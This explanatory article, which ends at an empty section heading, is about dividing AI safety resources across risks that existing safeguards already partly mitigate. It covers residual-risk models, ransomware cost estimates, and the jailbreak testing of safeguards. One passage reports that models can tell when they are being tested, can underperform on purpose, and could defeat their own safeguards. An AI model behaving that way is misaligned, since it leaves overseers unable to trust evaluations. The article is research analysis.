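# Allocating scarce safety effort across AI risks that are already partly mitigated

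## What does it mean to allocate safety effort across partly mitigated risks?

Allocating AI safety effort means dividing limited money, researchers, computing power and attention among the harms that AI could cause. These range from a customer-service program issuing unauthorised refunds to a model helping somebody build a biological weapon, or acting against its developer's intentions and escaping control. Most of these risks already have some defences. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, place filters around them and monitor how people use them, while governments test models and write rules. These measures leave the risks partly mitigated, meaning smaller than they would be with no safeguards but still above zero.

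Funders of safety work therefore have to judge whether one more researcher would do more good on a large risk with several defences, a smaller risk with none, or something else. They rarely face the easier choice between a problem nobody has worked on and one that is already solved.

### Who chooses, and what they divide

At an AI company, the safety team decides how to allocate its effort, and the executives above it decide how much of the company's resources the team gets. Computing power is the clearest example of a resource that safety work competes for. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this competition, starting from the fact that a chip being used for safety research can't also serve customers or train a stronger model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs all its computing power as one resource shared by training, research and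 customers, and does not disclose how it decides the split, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Safety work competes just as much for money and skilled people, and Anthropic's prospectus describes the returns on its safety investments as unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as their makers intend. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that the fund has £27 million for some 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. The institute also provides access to computing power and mentoring from its leading scientists. A senior scientist can follow only so many projects, a limit that is easy to overlook in a budget.

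A philanthropic funder usually starts with a sum of money. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, offers around $10 million, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. That would fund about five projects at the top of the range or a hundred at the bottom.

None of these resources converts freely into the others. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic reported that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July 2026. It warned that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on human expertise. A unit of effort is therefore a fixed amount of one named resource, such as a researcher-year or a block of compute.

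### Risk before and after safeguards

Inherent risk is the probability or expected size of a harm without any safeguards. For a chatbot with no refusal training and no filters, it might be the chance that a novice obtains working instructions for a nerve agent. A safeguard is any technical, organisational or legal measure that lowers the probability or size of the harm, such as a filter that blocks the chatbot's dangerous answers. Residual risk is the risk that remains given how well the existing safeguards actually work. In this example, it is the chance that someone gets the instructions despite the filter. *Inherent and Residual Risk*, a State of Tennessee guide for public managers, illustrates the difference with water running through a filter, where the water above is the inherent risk and the smaller pool below is the residual risk.

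Residual risk depends on how well safeguards work in practice. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists several definitions of *residual risk*, and most describe what is left once security measures or controls are in place. But a control can be in place and do very little. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, gives the example of guardrails that learned from past attacks and may miss new ones. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, mentions approval steps that reviewers treat as a formality. It counts a safeguard only when tests show that it works under realistic failure. Nobody has yet validated the method in practice, but this rule is sound for estimating residual risk, because an organisation that assumes untested safeguards work may underestimate the risk that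 remains.

Inherent risk is the less well-defined of the two ideas, because it describes a hypothetical world without safeguards. *Inherently Confusing*, an article by the risk consultancy Risktec, points out that ISO 31000 and several other risk standards do not mention the concept. Someone has to decide which safeguards to imagine removing. It could be only the screen around the chatbot, or also the training that makes the model refuse, or also the laws that restrict the sale of precursor chemicals. Each choice gives a different inherent risk for the same chatbot with the same users.

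To compare risks that differ in size as well as in likelihood, analysts multiply the two:

expected loss = probability of the harm × size of the harm

Srivastava splits the probability further, into the chance that the system fails and the chance that a failure causes harm despite the controls. In a made-up example, an AI agent that issues refunds tries to overpay on 1% of requests, and an overpayment costs $400 on average. Without a control, every attempt succeeds, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 1 × $400, or $4 per request. A check on the company's server that stops 95% of these attempts lowers the expected loss to 0.01 × 0.05 × $400, or 20 cents per request.

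Srivastava limits the formula to harm that follows from a technical failure, so misuse and harmful but intended behaviour need separate treatment. Srivastava also does not convert damage such as lost trust or discrimination into money in order to add it up. Anyone who compares different kinds of AI risk will eventually face the same difficulty of measuring unlike harms on one scale.

### What one more unit buys

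Marginal benefit is the reduction in expected loss from one more unit of effort, given what is already being done. Suppose an engineer can halve the rate at which the refund agent tries to overpay. Without the server check, that work would save $2 per request. With the check running, the same improvement saves only 10 cents, because the check already prevents most of the loss.

Average benefit is the total reduction so far divided by the effort spent on it. If the server check took two engineer-months and saves $3.80 per request, its average benefit is $1.90 per request for each engineer-month, however little a third month would add. Reports on past work tend to show averages because a team can count what it spent and achieved. Someone dividing a new budget needs to forecast the marginal benefit, which is the reduction that additional effort would bring.

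The two figures diverge because of diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of effort reduces risk by less than the one before. The first filter on a chatbot may stop the well-known tricks that thousands of users copy from one another, while later filters stop tricks that fewer people use. For older hazards, *Reducing Risk*, a report from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), observed that the country had already applied the most obvious controls to the most obvious problems, and that the cost of dealing with the remaining ones was rising. Gan models AI research with a similar curve. In one illustrative setting, halving the compute for capability research slows progress only to about 71% of its former pace, so the second half of the compute contributes much less than the first. Diminishing returns are only a tendency, because a unit of effort that completes a half-built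 safeguard can be worth more than the units that started it.

Opportunity cost is the benefit of the best alternative that a choice rules out. If a researcher spends a year on a chatbot's filters, for example, the opportunity cost is whatever they would have achieved by working on the security of the model's files instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside a model), argues that heavy spending on interpretability could leave systems less safe overall if the money comes out of behavioural safeguards that would reduce risk sooner. It advises investors to estimate the marginal gain in safety against other uses of the same resource before they commit large sums. The survey does not include such an estimate, and a good one would be hard to produce for most safety work.

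### Three risks and ten units

This example uses invented numbers. Three risks, A, B and C, would each do the same amount of harm if they occurred, and their probabilities all cover the same period.

| Risk | Probability without safeguards | Probability now | Reduction so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 2% | 18 points (90%) |
| B | 5% | 5% | none |
| C | 3% | 1% | 2 points (67%) |

Ten units of effort are available beyond what keeps the present safeguards running, and we assume for now that work on one risk doesn't affect the others. Because the harms are equal, reducing the probability by one percentage point is worth the same for every risk, so the aim is to remove as many of the remaining eight percentage points as possible.

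Dividing the ten units in proportion to inherent risk, the risk each danger would pose if nobody did anything about it, is a mistake because it assigns effort to reductions that have already been made. A would get about seven units, B two and C one. But earlier work has already removed 18 of A's 20 points, so seven units would go towards the remaining two points, while B, which has the largest remaining risk at five points, would get two units.

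A risk's inherent size is still useful for some decisions. Srivastava classes a system as high-consequence by the harm it could do before controls, and keeps it in that class after controls are added, so that it always faces stricter demands for evidence. That makes sense for A, where a collapse of the safeguards would bring back up to 18 points. The possibility of collapse is a reason to test and maintain the existing safeguards, which is a separate use of effort from improving them.

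The opposite mistake is to send all ten units to B because A's risk has already fallen by nine-tenths. A's remaining 2% is still twice what is left at C, and it may take little effort to reduce. If one unit would halve A's remaining risk but cut B's by only a tenth, it would remove a full percentage point at A and half a point at B, even though B is the larger risk and has no safeguards. B may have none because nobody has tried to build one, or because several teams tried and found nothing that works.

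Safety rules can encourage this kind of writing-off. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls on developers to state a risk tolerance, the most risk they will accept, and to keep residual risk below it. In established safety practice, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes it, the person responsible for a residual risk decides whether to accept it or apply more resources. A tolerance is useful for deciding whether to release a product. But with a tolerance of 3% in the example, A and C both pass, even if a percentage point of risk reduction would take less effort at A than anywhere else.

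### Why the history and the remaining level are not enough

Suppose that reducing A from 20% to 2% took nine units of effort, an average of two points per unit. A tenth unit could match that average only by eliminating all the remaining risk. How much it would actually remove depends on how the first nine units reduced the risk. If each unit removed the same share of the remaining risk, that share was about 23%, so the first unit removed about 4.5 points and a tenth would remove about 0.45. If one early safeguard produced nearly all of the reduction and the later units achieved almost nothing, a tenth unit like those later ones may achieve nothing either. If the team is one unit away from finishing a monitor that catches most of the remaining cases, the tenth unit could remove 1.5 points. A table of past results would show the same fall from 20% to 2% over nine units in all three cases.

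The residual level is more informative because it limits how much further work can reduce each risk, to two points for A and one for C. But it can also mislead, because existing work may be what keeps a risk low. In 1986 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency asked 75 of its professionals to compare 31 environmental problems. *Comparative Risk*, an encyclopedia entry, recounts that their 1987 report found the agency's priorities followed public opinion more closely than the professionals' own estimates of risk. The professionals ranked indoor air pollution relatively high and hazardous waste sites relatively low, while the public did the reverse. The report also acknowledged that some problems might be small because the agency was working on them. A low residual risk is therefore not a good reason to withdraw the effort that keeps it low, or to assume that more effort would be wasted.

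What is missing is tractability, the share of the remaining risk that a unit of effort removes. The value of the next unit is then

marginal benefit = remaining probability × share removed by the unit × size of the harm

B has two and a half times as much probability remaining as A. If the harms are equal, a unit of effort therefore reduces expected harm more at A than at B only if it removes more than two and a half times as large a share of the remaining probability. At C, the share would have to be more than five times as large as at B. These ratios apply only to the first unit. That unit lowers the remaining probability of the risk it is spent on and may also change the share that the next unit can remove, so the comparison has to be made again.

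Estimating such shares requires an account of how the harm would occur. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes modeling cyberattacks step by step, with and without help from a language model, to find the bottlenecks where defensive resources would help most. A 2% risk that depends on one bottleneck may be much easier to reduce than a 2% risk with a dozen independent routes. The table above doesn't include this information for A, B or C, and without it for each successive unit, nobody can say where the ten units should go.

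## How much risk remains after the safeguards now in use?

Analysts usually have to estimate the components of residual AI risk separately and combine them, because most of the harms are too rare or too new to have left a record. Cybercrime is an exception. Criminals were breaking into companies long before AI could help them, and police forces, government agencies and security firms publish some figures on how often criminals attempt attacks, how often they succeed and what the damage costs.

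### From a scenario to a number

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which the organisation SaferAI released in December 2025, begins with a choice of scenarios. Combining every type of attacker, target and method of attack would give 560 of them for cybercrime, far too many to study. In a companion paper that applies the method, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine, ranging from an amateur who redirects invoices to a state that steals missile designs. For each scenario they estimate four quantities and multiply them:

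expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Attackers and attempts are separate terms because AI can affect them differently. It may draw in people who could not have mounted an attack before, and it may let existing criminals work faster.

The probability of success needs the most work. In ransomware, for example, criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. They have to break into the network, gain administrator rights, move to other machines, copy the data out and encrypt what is left. Murray and colleagues count an attack as successful only if every step succeeds, so they multiply the steps together, estimating each one on the assumption that the step before it worked:

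P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(last step, given the step before it)

They then make the estimates twice, once for attackers without useful AI and once for attackers who have it. The first set, the baseline, draws on incident reports, surveys and case studies, mostly from the years before criminals widely used AI. One expert reviewed each baseline. To test this kind of review, the SaferAI team once falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. That result is reassuring, but the test involved only one reviewer.

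No comparable record exists for attackers with AI, so the team works from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It uses Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Experts imagine an AI system that can solve a given task and all easier ones, but none that are harder. They estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that system would be to complete each step of the attack. For each estimate, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group, and answer again.

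Each expert must give 50 such answers for a single scenario, over weeks or months. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine agreed to take part, and they covered only one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to simulate five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

### A ransomware attack on a small company

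The scenario that the nine experts worked on is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. The baseline assumes ten criminal groups of about ten people each, and each group makes 200 attempts a year. An attempt succeeds 6.4% of the time. A success costs the victim about $0.8 million, made up of $650,000 for recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since only about 30% of victims pay. The expected loss is therefore

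10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The step estimates put the success rate at 65% for moving between machines, 90% for collecting the data, 90% for keeping a channel open to the attackers' own servers, and 80% for the final encryption. Multiplied together, these give 42%. The whole attack is estimated to succeed only 6.4% of the time, so the remaining steps, which include breaking in and gaining administrator rights, are the larger obstacle, with a combined success rate of about 15%.

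A single figure would conceal how uncertain the inputs are, so Murray and colleagues turn each estimate into a range of possible values, each with its own likelihood. A computer draws one value for every quantity, multiplies them and repeats the process 100,000 times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. When attackers use the AI of October 2025 and the inputs come from the simulated experts, 90% of the results fall between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year, a roughly 200-fold difference.

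For recovery costs alone, multiplying the low ends of all the estimates gives about $0.3 million, and multiplying the high ends gives about $9.5 billion. Simulation gives a narrower range, $6 million to $1.4 billion, because the numbers of attackers and attempts, the success rate and the damage are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

When Murray and colleagues compared average simulated losses with and without AI, the loss rose with AI in this scenario and in six of the other eight. Phishing by amateurs rose the most. The most likely loss with AI in this scenario is $103 million, close to the $102 million estimated without it, but the two figures were calculated differently. The first is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a long upper tail, while the second is the product of best guesses, so their closeness doesn't show that AI makes no difference.

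The estimated loss fell in the two remaining scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But at least part of the fall is probably an artefact, because the experts also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even when nothing about the attack has changed.

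There are other reasons to distrust the totals. On the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimate of the increase was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The ranges describe uncertainty about the average year, so a rare attack that does enormous damage may count for too little. The estimates may also be more closely linked than the simulation allows. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper that Murray co-wrote, observes that most current models treat their inputs as independent, usually without justification. Even with ten inputs, there are 45 pairs to check for links. In the ransomware model, for instance, the number of attackers does not depend on the chance of success, though more criminals would presumably try an attack that had started to work. If both rise together, the simulation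 understates the worst outcomes.

Murray and colleagues themselves advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### Adding the safeguards

These figures measure risk without safeguards, not residual risk, because in the model every attacker has full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out because, they argued, determined attackers could already get round most of them. They suggest that a later version could include an access factor, the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted use of the system.

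The factor should apply only to the loss that AI adds. An attacker who cannot get past the safeguards can still attack without AI, so the calculation would be

loss with safeguards = loss without AI + access × (loss with full access − loss without AI)

Suppose criminals cause $100 million of damage a year without AI and would cause $300 million with full access to it. If safeguards keep out three-quarters of them, the loss is $150 million, which is the original $100 million plus a quarter of the $200 million that full access would add. Even perfect safeguards on the model would leave the original $100 million. The loss could be higher than $150 million, since the most skilled groups are probably both the most likely to get past the safeguards and the most destructive once they do.

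*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for estimating how much safeguards reduce misuse. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's example, the developer and its AI assistant are hypothetical, and the threat is a novice with less than $30,000 who wants to cause large-scale harm.

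The developer first hires a red team, people who try to defeat the safeguards. They try to get useful answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many requests each member fulfils over the hours they spend. An answer scores between 0, for no help, and 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. The developer tests account bans separately. Testers keep their accounts, because locking them out would waste their time, but the developer adds to their recorded hours for each ban they would have received.

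The developer then has to convert the hours spent evading safeguards into an estimate of risk. This requires knowing how a novice's chance of success grows with time spent and how long novices are willing to keep going. In a simplified example with invented numbers, 100 novices start, and anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of causing the harm.

| Situation | Months of work needed | Novices who last that long | Expected successes |
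|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 12 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 3 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 8 | 10 | 1.0 |

Evading the safeguards adds five months to the three months of work. The safeguards prevent 3 of the 3.6 successes that the unprotected assistant would have added, or 83%. Most of that benefit comes from novices who give up between the third month and the eighth. The safeguards would delay groups prepared to spend two years but would prevent very few of their successes.

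How long would-be attackers persist therefore matters as much as how long the safeguards hold, but it is much harder to measure. Clymer and colleagues estimate it partly from surveys of experts. Their procedure is still clearly better than reporting the red team's hours alone, because the developer must say what those hours are supposed to prevent.

### Compared with what?

In the table, one success is expected with the protected assistant, but 0.4 would have been expected without it. Subtracting that leaves 0.6, the marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with the technology and the risk without it. Much of the disagreement about AI misuse is over what to count as the risk without the technology.

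The idea entered the AI debate through open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) objected that earlier warnings often failed to show what these models added to existing dangers. Their framework, as summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), has six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, assesses the existing risk, assesses the existing defences, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. A related policy brief proposed comparing open models with either closed models or older technology.

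Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk from open models was low in some cases. For threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, they concluded that the research of the time could not establish how large it was. Readers can easily mistake this conclusion for a finding that open models were safe.

Murray and colleagues use the strictest comparison, a world without useful AI. This comparison captures the effect of AI as a whole, but such a world is becoming hard to observe. Jackson and colleagues warn that as criminals build AI into their routine work, nobody will have figures for attacks made without AI. Researchers would then have to recruit people and compare those who use AI with those who don't.

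In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, some with leading AI models and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Because odds differ from probabilities, a 10% success rate in the internet group, for example, would correspond to about 34% in the AI group. Writing a protocol is only one step towards harm, since someone would still need the materials and skill to carry it out.

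Clymer and colleagues compare the world with and without a particular assistant. This comparison suits a developer deciding whether to release a product, but the world without that product still contains competitors' models. If five companies offer models that are equally helpful to criminals, withdrawing one changes almost nothing, because the criminals switch to another. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk near zero, even though the five models together may have doubled the damage. Similarly, ten releases that each add 5% to the risk left by the one before would raise it by 63% in total.

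Loss of control over an AI system could not happen in a world without AI, so there is no baseline harm to subtract when estimating how much harm AI adds.

Developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks, use the same idea but call it uplift. Some set a threshold at the point where a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Jackson and colleagues agree that this is the right area to worry about, but object that the phrase is too vague to enforce consistently. Someone has to decide how much help is meaningful and whether to compare it with help from a textbook, a search engine or a rival's model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the frameworks also differ in how they define risk levels, how often they require tests, and how much margin they leave between a test result and the threshold. One company's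 "high" rating is therefore hard to compare with another's.

Total remaining risk is a better starting point than marginal risk for dividing safety effort. A funder can pay for better backups at small companies, which reduce the damage from ransomware whether or not the attackers use AI. Subtracting the baseline risk would hide that opportunity. Marginal risk is still useful to a developer because it is the most that the developer's own safeguards can remove. A filter on one company's model cannot prevent attacks that would happen without that model.

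### How much effort the safeguards withstand

The best public measurements of safeguard strength come from the UK AI Security Institute, which has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. Its red team looks for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. A universal jailbreak is the most serious kind because it works on almost any question.

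The AI Security Institute's red team needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, according to the UK Government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute puts the increase at about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. These gains apply to models with the strongest safeguards and to certain categories of malicious request. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested, and the strength of protection varied between companies.

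A 40-fold increase in effort does not mean a 40-fold reduction in risk. The time needed could rise, for example, from ten minutes to just under seven hours. That would put off the merely curious, but Clymer and colleagues count a misuse attempt as serious only if the person spends more than two weeks on it, and seven hours is a small part of that. However, the testers are experts, and a novice might need far longer or never succeed.

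The novice may not have to search for a jailbreak, though, because once somebody publishes a universal one, other people can copy it in minutes. The hours the expert spent finding it then no longer protect against anyone. In the hypothetical safety case, the developer pays people to report jailbreaks, buys them on the black market and updates its defences every 24 hours. The red team's hours measure only how long the first break-in takes, so estimating the remaining risk also requires some measure of how quickly real developers find and close these gaps.

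The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, which makes its results more independent than a developer's tests of its own product. However, it works closely with the industry. It helps companies strengthen the safeguards it tests, and OpenAI and Microsoft support its Alignment Project. In May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing. Close access is probably necessary for good tests, and these ties do not show that the results are biased. They do mean that the most independent public evidence comes from an organisation that needs the continued cooperation of the companies it assesses.

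*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that developers' frameworks set risk thresholds by what a model can do. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to its threshold for high risk. Anthropic said that its next model would quite possibly need its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and later released a model with them. Crossing a threshold leads to stronger safeguards, but the developer's rating doesn't measure how much risk remains once they are in place. In the refund agent example, the rating is closer to a measure of the agent's tendency to overpay than of the money the company still loses.

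The institute's published results cover models released up to October 2025. By May 2026, it was reporting that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling faster than before, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. As capabilities grow, safeguards have to improve just to keep the residual risk the same. If a new model doubles the damage that AI adds when attackers have full access, its developer has to halve their access to offset the increase.

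### Why tested safeguards can be weaker in use

A red team is a small sample of the people who will eventually attack a system. Clymer and colleagues expect safeguards to weaken after release as more people try to defeat them. Their hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing, forecasts the risk a month ahead and restricts access if necessary. An estimate made only once, before release, would gradually become too optimistic even if it was done correctly.

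Both the safeguards and the model's behaviour may also differ between testing and use. Clymer and colleagues have to assume that the model does not behave better during an evaluation than it will afterwards. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were concerned about models that can tell when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when instructed to, though it had seen no evidence of them attempting this spontaneously. This is a secondary concern for misuse by novices but a central one for loss of control, where the model itself may defeat the safeguards and the problem a test was meant to detect could produce a reassuring result.

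Reports from real use partly support these doubts. Murray and colleagues cite cases from 2025 in which AI systems gave criminals meaningful help with cyberattacks despite their developers' safeguards. These cases show that the access factor is above zero, but not how far above, because nobody knows how many other criminals tried and gave up. Jackson and colleagues add that databases of software flaws don't usually record whether AI played a part in an attack, so even the successful attempts are hard to count.

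### What can be compared despite the uncertainty

Murray and colleagues think their results can help set priorities even though the exact figures are unreliable. Their claim is more convincing for some comparisons than for others.

A defender choosing between two steps of the same ransomware attack needs to know only at which step a month of work would cut the attacker's chance of success by the larger share. The model multiplies its terms, so halving the chance of a break-in halves the expected loss, whether that loss is $8.8 million or $1.75 billion. Uncertainty about the number of criminal groups or the average ransom doesn't change the choice, because it affects both options equally.

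Someone choosing between ransomware and biological weapons needs to know the absolute size of each risk, and the errors in the two estimates are largely unrelated, so they do not cancel. In the example of three risks and ten units, B's remaining probability of 5% was two and a half times A's 2%. If real estimates for A and B were as uncertain as the ransomware figure, which has a 200-fold range, a gap of that size would be weak evidence that B was the larger risk.

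A funder in that position can repeat the comparison with the low estimate for B and the high estimate for A. If B still ranks higher, the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. If the order reverses, the funder can't choose from the residual estimates alone and has to examine more closely how much of each risk another unit of work would remove.

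## How quickly does further protection lose value?

A funder dividing ten units of effort among risks A, B and C has to know how much risk each additional unit would remove. A return curve shows this by plotting the remaining risk, or the chance of having solved a problem, against total effort. Analysts mostly use three shapes of curve, which can lead to very different recommendations for a risk that has already received a lot of work.

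### A fixed share each time

In the simplest case, each unit of effort removes the same share of whatever risk is left. If the risk is R before the new work starts and each unit removes a share s, then

remaining risk after x units = R × (1 − s)^x

If each unit of safety effort removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, the risk and the marginal benefit of further effort both decline exponentially, at the same rate. For example, with an initial risk of 10% and a share of 20%, the first unit removes 2 percentage points, the second 1.6 and the third 1.28.

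Independent safeguards have diminishing returns because an attack has to get past all of them, which means their failure rates multiply. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) models a computer user who can buy several protections, each of which cuts the probability of a loss by some factor. Similarly, if one filter misses a fifth of harmful requests and a second, unrelated filter also misses a fifth, only 4% get through both.

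A stack of filters follows the exponential curve exactly only if the filters are equally effective, cost the same and work independently. In practice, a sensible developer first installs the filters that remove the most risk for the money, so later spending removes a smaller share of the remaining risk. Lelarge shows that buying protections in this order gives a log-convex curve, provided that the buyer can also buy part of a protection. On such a curve, each unit of spending removes the same share of the remaining risk as the unit before it, or a smaller one. Exponential decline is the most favourable log-convex curve because the share stays constant.

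### Problems of unknown difficulty

Much safety research, unlike adding filters to a stack, tackles problems that researchers may or may not solve, and half a solution might not lower the risk at all. One example is finding a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding its aims. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, derived a rule for such problems in a series of posts on setting research priorities.

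He assumes that a problem is solved once total effort reaches some amount D, and that any less achieves nothing. Nobody knows D, even roughly. As a guide, the rule applies when no tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 researcher-years, has more than a 30% chance of containing D. A simple way to represent this much uncertainty is to treat every doubling of effort as equally likely to contain D, so that D is as likely to lie between 10 and 20 researcher-years as between 1,000 and 2,000.

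Let a be the smallest plausible difficulty and b the largest. The chance that D is below x is the share of the distance from a to b that x has covered, measured on a logarithmic scale:

chance of success by x = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Its slope at x is 1/x, so one more unit of effort adds

marginal chance of success = 1 / (x × ln(b/a))

Since ln(b/a) is constant, the marginal chance is proportional to 1/x. The table applies the formulas to an invented problem that could take anything from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years.

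| Researcher-years so far | Chance of success by then | Chance that the next year succeeds, as forecast at the start | The same chance if the problem is still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 50% | 0.11% | 0.22% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 0.011% | 0.043% |

Each doubling of effort adds 7.5 percentage points, but doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 takes a hundred times as much extra effort as doubling from 10 to 20.

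The last column differs from the forecast because it takes into account that earlier work has failed. If 1,000 researcher-years have passed without a solution, D must lie between 1,000 and 10,000, and the next year's chance of success is four times the original forecast. A funder choosing between two unsolved problems should use these updated figures. They fall more slowly than 1/x: increasing past effort from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 divides the chance by five, rather than ten. Cotton-Barratt also considers starting with a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit on difficulty. The updated chance is then again exactly proportional to 1/x.

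The width of the range matters surprisingly little. Under the original forecast, an extra unit of effort is half as likely to solve a problem whose difficulty could span six orders of magnitude as one that spans three, if both have received the same effort. The effort that problems receive can differ by far more than a factor of two. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, therefore leaves the width out of his simple model of AI safety work, which compares preparing for AI that arrives early with preparing for AI that arrives late. In that model, x is all the effort the problem will receive before someone needs the answer, including other people's future work. He warns that his conclusions could change substantially if returns diminish at another rate.

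### Whole fields of research

The logarithmic rule can also describe a field with many separate problems. Suppose that ten problems need about one researcher-year each, ten need about 10 and ten need about 100, and that the harder problems are no more valuable on average. Solving the first group takes 10 researcher-years, the second 100 and the third 1,000, for the same benefit each time. Cotton-Barratt shows that roughly this pattern appears whether researchers choose the best problems first or the easiest. If they work on every problem at once, returns fall more slowly. In one of his simulations, doubling total effort cut the marginal benefit by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under the logarithmic rule.

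Some evidence supports the logarithmic pattern. If returns are logarithmic and spending grows exponentially, results should arrive at a steady pace. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of newly approved drugs in the United States grew roughly linearly while research spending grew exponentially, but approvals could have stayed steady for other reasons, such as changes in regulation. He also cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic returns in mature fields and square-root returns in young ones, judged by the number of first-rate contributors. With square-root returns, ten times the effort reduces the value of the next unit to about a third, compared with a tenth under the logarithmic rule. AI safety is a young field, so the logarithmic rule may undervalue further work on it, although a count of contributors is only a rough measure of progress.

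### When the logarithmic rule fails

The rule depends on not knowing how difficult the problem is, and people often know something about that. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a project that includes 1,000 units of routine work as well as an unpredictable part. Its difficulty can't be below 1,000 and may well be close to it, so the chance of success doesn't rise steadily from the start. In the opposite case, a slow method is certain to work at 100,000 units, and there is a large chance that the difficulty is exactly that. Researchers may also be able to see that a solution is not close.

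Other problems have no hidden threshold. The forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* describes a heap of rubbish in a back yard, where each payment to a haulier removes about the same amount until the heap is gone. The post also notes that some problems have no solution. The formula for a single problem assumes success is certain by b, so it overstates the chance of success whenever the problem might be impossible.

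A curve can also look logarithmic without being so. Another forum post, *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, argues that if some lines of enquiry are many orders of magnitude more promising than others, total progress has a ceiling. Returns would still look roughly logarithmic over a wide range of effort.

The choice between an exponential and a logarithmic curve matters most for risks that have already had a lot of attention. If each unit removes 5% of the remaining risk, the value of the next unit falls by 99% between the 10th unit and the 100th. Under the logarithmic curve's 1/x rule, it falls by 90%. By the 1,000th unit, the value is practically zero on the exponential curve but still 1% of the 10th unit's value under the 1/x rule, which could be worth having if the harm is large enough.

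### Little benefit before a threshold

With S-shaped returns, early work achieves little, later work achieves a lot, and the gains then tail off. Hausken (2006), in *Returns to information security investment*, studied curves of this kind, including

remaining risk = R / (1 + g × (e^(hx) − 1))

where a small g delays the gains and h sets how fast they come. If R is 10%, g is 0.01 and h is 1, the first unit lowers the risk only to 9.8%. The fifth unit lowers it from 6.5% to 4.0%, and by the eighth it is down to 0.3%.

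Early work on a safeguard achieves little when the safeguard has several parts and needs almost all of them. Protecting half the copies of a model's weights does little to stop a thief who can take one of the others. A monitoring system may take months to build before it catches anything. Attackers may also give up once defences reach a certain level, as they do in the model from *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026).

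A funder who looks only at the next unit will undervalue this kind of work. The first unit in the example removes 0.2 percentage points, but seven units together remove 9.2, an average of 1.3 each. It makes more sense to compare the whole seven-unit programme with other uses of seven units. A funder who can fund only two units should probably spend them elsewhere, because they would remove only 0.6 points. Poor early results are also hard to interpret, since a programme that is about to reach its threshold and one that will never work can look the same after two units.

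### The Gordon–Loeb model

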